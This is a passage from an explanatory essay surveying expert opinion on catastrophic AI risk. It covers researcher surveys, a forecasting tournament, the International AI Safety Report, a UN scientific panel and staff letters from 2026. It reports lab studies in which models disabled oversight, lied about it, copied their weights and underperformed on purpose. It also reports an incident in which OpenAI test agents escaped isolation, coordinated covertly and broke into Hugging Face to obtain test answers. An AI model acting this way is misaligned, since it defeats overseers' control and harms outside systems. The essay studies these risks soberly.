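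None of the categories that the UCL team lists is about machines doing AI research. The closest is the speed of development, with 1.6% of answers. The difference from Field's interviews is partly that AI systems were much worse at programming in the summer of 2024, and partly that frontier companies employ people who see such systems at work every day, while three quarters of the UCL respondents were in universities or research organisations. The method must also explain some of it, since Field was interviewing people about recursive self-improvement, so they talked about it. Twenty-five interviews can show how researchers reason about a danger, which a percentage can't, but they can't establish how many others think the same.

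*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 international experts set priorities among the risks of AI. In a Delphi study, the organisers question a panel, show its members a summary of the group's answers, and let them reconsider in a further round. This can correct careless first answers, as people learn that others have noticed something they missed. But experts who move towards the group's answer may simply be following the crowd, the problem Goldman described with his guru. The priorities also don't measure probability, since an expert may rank a very unlikely disaster high because it would be so severe, or a likely one low because governments can do little about it.

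### Whether researchers want to slow down

Researchers can say how fast they want AI to progress without having to estimate the risk of extinction. Their answers to that question have varied too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, about 35% wanted AI to progress more slowly than it was, about 35% wanted it to go faster, and 27% were content with the pace. Of all respondents, 15.6% chose "much faster", three times as many as chose "much slower".

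The UCL team asked in 2024 whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". Tech Brew reports that 29% of respondents were in favour and about four in ten were against.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle presents this as a sign that unease about the pace of development is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". That was already true in 2023, when over a third of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey wanted slower progress.

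The figures of 35%, 40% and "more than half" can't establish that the field is turning against its own work, because each comes from a different question. Researchers may be turning against it, and the events of 2026 would be reason enough. A researcher who likes the present pace would reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting anything to slow down, and one who wants companies to pause their largest models might be glad to see the rest of AI speed up. "Slowing or stopping" combines two very different policies, so almost everyone in that majority might want only a slightly slower pace. How well the result represents the profession depends, as with every survey here, on whom the organisers invited and how many of them replied.

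Researchers can also want to slow down without fearing extinction, because they worry about jobs, misinformation or the power of a few companies. The UCL answers suggest that these worries come to mind more readily than extinction does.

| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,718 authors of AI papers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% existential risk; at most 12.0% with related categories |
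| The wider sample of 4,260 in the same survey | Balance of risks and benefits | 9% say that the risks are greater |
| 1,321 authors from leading AI venues, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%; 47% say 10% or more |
| 111 people with AI training or experience (Field's 2025 survey) | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agree |
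| The same 111 people | Whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% agree |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, no cause named | Median 25% |
| Authors from leading AI venues, 2023 (The Decoder) | Preferred pace of AI progress | About 35% slower, about 35% faster |
| Authors of AI papers, 2024 (Tech Brew) | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible | 29% for, about 40% against |
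| AI researchers, autumn 2026 (Sandle) | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

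## AI specialists against trained forecasters

The AI researchers in these surveys are not experts on forecasting, a weakness that a better response rate would not fix. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, compared AI specialists with superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters thought AI was much less dangerous than the specialists did, so people who doubt the specialists can find better support in the tournament than in any survey.

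### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI. The other experts worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general.

Most of the superforecasters had earned that title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The others had done very well on a public forecasting website. Independent analysts chose the experts from those who applied. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk, which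 probably put off people who had no views on it.

Participants went through four stages:

1. They made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. They did the same in mixed teams.
4. They read a summary of another team's forecasts and arguments, and revised once more.

The organisers could reward accuracy on short-term questions once the answers were known, but they could not reward a correct prediction of extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed rewarding forecasters on long-term questions for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. If the others are honestly trying to be right, a forecaster's best guess at their answer should be close to his or her own best estimate of the truth. However,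 forecasters who all make the same mistake still score well under this method. The tournament also gave prizes for good explanations to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

### What each side predicted

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome of AI by 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster |
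|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was about eight times as high. Experts also gave higher estimates for extinction from nuclear and biological causes, but the difference was much larger for AI. The specialists' 3% estimate for extinction is not far from the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, though that question also covered permanent disempowerment.

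Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views". Two groups of perfectly rational people who pooled their evidence should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. The researchers also found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much risk others would predict.

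Some readers blamed the tournament itself. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who made robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions. The institute says its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories, so McCluskey may not have met them.

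### The search for the question that divides them

The institute ran a smaller follow-up project in April and May 2023, on AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

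The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

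The 20% and 0.12% figures are not representative of AI specialists and superforecasters respectively, because the organisers chose the two groups for their strong disagreement. The tournament's medians are more representative.

Each side could summarise the other's best arguments, so the disagreement did not come mainly from ignorance of them. One participant thought that sceptics were listing the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying their probabilities, while concerned participants were doing the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five separate failures, each with a 30% chance, its probability is about 0.2%. If survival requires five separate successes, each with an 80% chance, its probability is about 33%. Both calculations are correct, but they cannot show which list is realistic.

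The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change people's minds. The crux that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that the best models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off.

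A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR reached that conclusion, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap between them. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4%. They considered the second result more likely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by about 5%. The best crux was therefore useful mainly because a few years without that finding would reassure the concerned group.

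The median sceptic would raise the risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding. Sceptics gave the finding a median probability of 1%, compared with 25% in the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of danger.

The two sides also trusted different people. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said it would not change their own estimates.

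### A disagreement largely about when

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate of the year by which AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

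The sceptics expected delays because they thought some important tasks might still need people, robots would lag behind software, and businesses would be slow to adopt new systems. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and that societies would react to early signs of danger.

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

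| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

How much of the gap was about timing depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, but the gap was 27 points. Over the thousand years, the concerned group's estimate for the wider set was only a third higher, and the gap was 10 points. On either measure, extending the period removes most of the disagreement about the wider set of outcomes.

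Forecasts for the year 3023, or even for 2100, deserve little trust. Most research on forecasting skill covers events no more than two years ahead, and Rosenberg and colleagues say of long-range technological forecasts, "There is no evidence that anyone can do this well."

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those were about AI benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

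| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

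This is limited evidence that specialists predict AI's abilities better. The four results are not independent, because rapid improvement in the same kind of model produced all of them. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, which made them less accurate there. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

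Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended existing trends, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The institute also found no significant link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Readers therefore cannot use the scores to judge whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate.

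The superforecasters' mistake still matters because one of their reasons for confidence was that dangerous AI was a long way off. When they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimated chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to about 1%. Faster progress weakens that reason for a low estimate, but not others, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

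### Newer panels, but no newer extinction figure

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as an affordable system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

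The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. An 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, give an overall chance of roughly 40%, so a headline that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the result. The question is also about what panellists will agree on. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report after readers objected to how it had presented answers to another question of this kind.

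In 2022, superforecasters had expected the economy to change much more slowly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 3.8% chance of world output growing by more than 15% in one year by 2070. Such growth isn't the same as AGI, so the two figures don't measure a change in their views. The panel did measure changes in opinion, by asking the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the superforecasters' average started lower but rose more, by 0.39 to 7.89, while the experts' rose by 0.20 to 8.06.

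Both groups' forecasts may still be too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours.

The 2026 update contains no estimate of extinction. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked about the effects on society if AI sped up its own development. It was a pilot study with the institute and had only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The tournament's estimates of 3% and 0.38% date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2026 answers also cannot show whether the attack on Hugging Face that July changed the views of the sceptics, who had said they wanted real demonstrations.

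### Two kinds of expertise

Superforecasters have predicted events better than most people, but mainly on political and economic questions that were settled within months. They often begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. That works well for elections and coups, which have happened many times, but there is no obvious base rate for machines more capable than people. Sceptics thought of past technologies that had spread slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

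Specialists know more about AI, and the benchmark results suggest that this helps them predict what it will be able to do. It helps less with predicting how governments will react or whether a pathogen could reach every island. Specialists may also have chosen their field because they already feared AI. Among all the tournament's experts, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is a reason to discount the number of specialists who are worried, but not their arguments.

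### Why 0.38% is not "science fiction"

Even the superforecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at about 1 in 260, and the chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity at about 1 in 47. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, which few people would call science fiction, at 4%, less than twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. They also thought AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share.

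Even a low probability of so much harm can justify action, and someone could have signed the 2023 statement on extinction for that reason. *Big bang, low bar* draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their fears. It also calls the probabilities people give for an AI disaster "very far from tiny".

A critic could argue that the question's wording inflated the superforecasters' figure, since wording greatly changed the public's estimates of the same danger. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, but that does not show they are accurate with probabilities as small as 1 in 260.

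The label fits the opinion of one sceptic in the follow-up, who put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in a billion. Other sceptics objected to being thought unconcerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 1%, compared with the concerned group's 32%. Another sceptic called both a 1% and a 25% chance of that "too damn high" and argued that governments should respond to either in the same way.

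## The International AI Safety Report and other joint statements by governments and scientists

When governments or scientists issue a joint text, each participant can object to a sentence, so alarming claims tend to be weakened or removed during drafting. A warning that remains is informative, though it may be vague. In surveys and forecasting tournaments, by contrast, participants can give extreme answers without anyone else's approval.

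### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration says the most capable AI models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Its signatories included the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

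In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 governments acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and they named both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" as sources of danger. They did not define "catastrophic", give a probability or mention extinction, so it would be false to say that they warned of human extinction. The Declaration also covers human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

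### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also supported a scientific report on advanced AI and its risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the British government helped run it. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists advisers nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The countries were the 28 from the Bletchley summit plus Mexico and New Zealand. The United States nominated an official from its Commerce Department, China a scientist from its Academy of Sciences, and Japan someone from Sony.

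The United States is missing from the 2026 panel. Bengio and colleagues count 29 nations and the same three international bodies, so the common claim that more than 30 countries back the report is slightly wrong.

Secondhand accounts also overstate the number of authors. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the second edition as the work of more than 100 experts. That many people contributed, but just over 30 wrote it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a full draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

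Unlike the Declaration, the report therefore did not require any government's agreement. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government, or even of Bengio, so "a hundred experts agree" is a poor description of it.

The International AI Safety Report records disagreement in the text, usually with phrases such as "some experts" and "others". On loss of control, the 2026 edition cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible. Readers can look up both sets of arguments but cannot tell how many contributors accept each.

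### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems could not cause a loss of control in the strict sense, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They saw "early signs" of the necessary abilities, but no system could combine them reliably over long periods in the real world.

They argue that an AI system would need three things at once: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. The third condition resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. For example, a customer service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself, while an agent with access to cloud computing has many.

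The capabilities they list are:

- carrying out long plans without human help
- deceiving people
- inferring what people believe and want
- recognising its own situation, including when someone is testing it
- evading oversight
- persuading people
- copying itself and adapting to new circumstances

Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough.

Most of the evidence came from laboratories. In one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server. Other models scored unusually low on tests of their abilities after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions.

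Like Anthropic's blackmail test, these experiments are poor evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Telling a model to succeed "at all costs" practically invites it to break rules. Bengio and colleagues add that models usually failed in basic ways or that people caught them. Agents also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

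Two other experiments show how a machine can acquire a goal that nobody intended. In the first, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In the second, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Neither system was dangerous, but Wiener had worried about this kind of mistake in 1960.

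Bengio and colleagues attribute the split among experts to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. The sceptics they describe think either that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### How the wording has changed

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". The report's two full editions are more detailed.

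| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing systems | No "meaningful risk" of active loss of control | "Early signs" of relevant capabilities, but too weak |
| Conditions | Capabilities and their harmful use | Capabilities, harmful tendencies and environment |
| Recent progress | "Modest" | More advanced planning and undermining of oversight |
| Expert opinion on the risk | Implausible, likely, or modest but worth attention | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |
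| Worst outcome that some experts take seriously | "Marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | The same |

The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the technology in more worrying terms than the 2025 report, but it describes expert opinion in milder ones. In 2025, one group of experts considered loss of control "likely to occur". The 2026 summary of expert opinion no longer separates this group from experts who think only that the risk deserves attention. This may be only an editing change, and it is not evidence that anybody changed their mind.

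The 2025 edition was also more specific about timing. It said the necessary capabilities were unlikely within the next several years, but that nobody could rule them out if progress was "extremely rapid".

### After the attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, so its verdict on "current" systems soon became dated. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had already introduced shorter updates to the previous edition for this reason. In September 2026, Axios cited the February verdict as a judgement on "today's systems". Axios also mentioned recent incidents with AI agents, but these happened after the Safety Report was finished.

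The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face that July. The UN General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw quotes the panel's finding that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

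The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack in September. Its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings of a possible route to loss of control. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe case.

In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had coincided "in a real system, not a laboratory". These match the three conditions in the Safety Report. After the attack, the report's observation that such behaviour had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratory settings was out of date. People stopped the agents, so the attack did not show that agents could escape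 for good. The panel cautioned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

The panel also defined loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report did, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. An incident can meet that definition and fall far short of the Safety Report's. A headline that combined the panel's finding with the Safety Report's definition would greatly exaggerate what happened.

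### Scientists from China and the West

If the fear of catastrophe belonged only to Silicon Valley, few senior scientists in China would put their names to it. Several have.

In May 2024 the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others. The authors included Russell, Krueger and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Four worked at Chinese universities: Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu; and the policy scholars Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi.

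"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, warns that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". It gives no probability for these outcomes. It estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and calls for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper argues for policies and reports no new experiment, so its publication shows that the journal's editors took the subject seriously, but does not confirm the danger.

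The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue were among those who signed a statement calling for cooperation "to avert a catastrophe that could arise from unprecedented technology". They compared this with the cooperation that had helped to prevent nuclear war. Among other limits, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. After a meeting in Venice that September, participants wrote that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity".

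The Venice statement also claims that experts agree AI will probably surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, although AI Impacts had found wide disagreement about when. The signatures don't show how common fear of an AI catastrophe is among Chinese researchers, since the organisers invite the participants. They do show that the fear isn't confined to Silicon Valley or to people who profit from American AI companies.

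### Whether the panels were chosen for their views

The same few people are involved in several of these efforts. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, was first author of the *Science* article and helped to convene the Dialogues. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang advised on the Safety Report and signed both the article and the Beijing statement. The article and both editions of the report also share the phrase "marginalisation or extinction of humanity".

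By Goldman's reasoning, these texts are much weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Some of them also borrow from one another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), another international document, takes its description of expert opinion on loss of control from the Safety Report, so citing both for that point counts one source twice.

Two days after the UN panel's brief, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The Safety Report, which he chairs, makes much more guarded claims than he does, and not everyone who worked on it shares his views. Kapoor was one of the writers of the 2026 edition, and Narayanan and Dietterich were senior advisers. They may not have endorsed every sentence, but their participation makes the report hard to dismiss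 as the work of one camp.

The report's choice of topics may matter more than its choice of experts. The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered. The prominence of loss of control in the new edition therefore doesn't show how that risk ranks among all the harms of AI.

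Because of this objection, these panels cannot be used as a poll of the profession, but qualified scientists have still warned of catastrophe under their own names.

### Whether diplomatic texts are too vague to count

Governments that host summits, like the organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction, have a reason to keep a text vague, since a vague text can attract more endorsements. Before the declaration at India's AI summit in February 2026, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries endorsing it, according to Common Dreams.

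Neutral wording can also hide who is responsible for AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel adopted a definition of AI that obscures its designers and developers. The same objection applies to the phrase "AI systems operate outside of anyone's control", which omits the companies that built the systems and gave them access to computers.

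The Bletchley Declaration states that catastrophic harm from AI is possible, though it gives no probability, date or mechanism. The statement isn't trivial, because the American and Chinese governments are rivals that both want their AI industries to grow, and either could have insisted on a milder word than "catastrophic".

### Whether governments sign without acting

Signing a declaration commits a government to little, just as signing the 2023 statement on extinction committed Sam Altman to nothing specific. The United States agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and nominated an adviser for the 2025 report, but was absent from the 2026 panel. Much of the visible activity has consisted of more meetings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a six-week period in 2026 that included a G7 summit, a UN dialogue for all 193 member states and preparations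 for a Chinese conference in Shanghai.

Some authorities have gone further and written rules that name loss of control. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a Californian law includes it among the critical incidents that frontier AI developers should identify, report and respond to. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also treats it as a risk that companies must assess and reduce. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code's definition, under which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The existence of these rules doesn't show that companies can prevent loss of control.

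The scientists largely share the complaint about inaction. In *Science*, Bengio and his co-authors called society's response "incommensurate" with the possibility of rapid progress.

A government may also believe a warning but not act on it because it fears a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when two states would stop racing to build superintelligence. In a simpler version of its game, suppose each state values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −2, and any race has a 15% chance of ending in a catastrophe that hits both. The states have equal chances of winning if they both race or both pause, and a state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both paused.

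| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 for each |
| Both race | 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.125 for each |
| One races alone | 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 for the racer, −0.3 for the other |

Both states would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the loss from a catastrophe is 5 instead of 2, racing alone is worth only 0.10, so a state that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers that didn't cover a race between states. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the example doesn't depend on the risk being exactly 15%, and it shows that a government could sincerely sign a warning about catastrophe and keep racing.

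## Warnings from inside AI companies in 2026, and the charge of self-interest

AI companies are in much the same position as those two racing states, and in July 2026 more than a thousand of their employees said so in an open letter. In September, researchers at Anthropic went further and warned that AI could kill everyone. Critics replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to make their products sound dangerous.

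### The break-in at Hugging Face

The letter came days after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, in an isolated environment. The models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems and get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible.

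METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, which is slightly different from stealing the answers. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had also got into real computer systems. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards.

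### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised the letter, which came out on 28 July and is available in full on its own website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers write that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

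The signers' one request is that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools might include ways to verify that every company keeps to an agreed limit.

Many journalists reported that the staff had asked for a slowdown, when they had asked for a way to slow AI down. In ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, Hadas Gold begins by writing that they "urged the US government to slow the pace", and only then quotes what they asked for. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* has a similar headline, but the article beneath it is more accurate. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gets the request right in its headline.

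Some of the signers do want a slowdown, and said so in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down if they want to survive. Others were more cautious, including Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised the 2025 superintelligence statement for its lack of detail and had since joined OpenAI. He signed because he wanted a plan for slowing down, though he did not know whether or when anyone would need it.

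Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a similar reason, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nanda thought that a coordinated change of pace might become necessary and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good". He mentioned "risks" but not extinction, and gave no probability. His statement is evidence of support for the letter's request, not a forecast of disaster.

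The letter does not mention extinction or catastrophe either. Thezvi, a blogger who strongly supports it, thinks the organisers left them out so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, who worked with Kestin on a study of his own Harvard talk, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of tests today or to future machines that replace humanity. The letter therefore shows that its signers consider losing control of AI a real risk, but it does not show how many of them expect anyone to die.

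### How many employees signed

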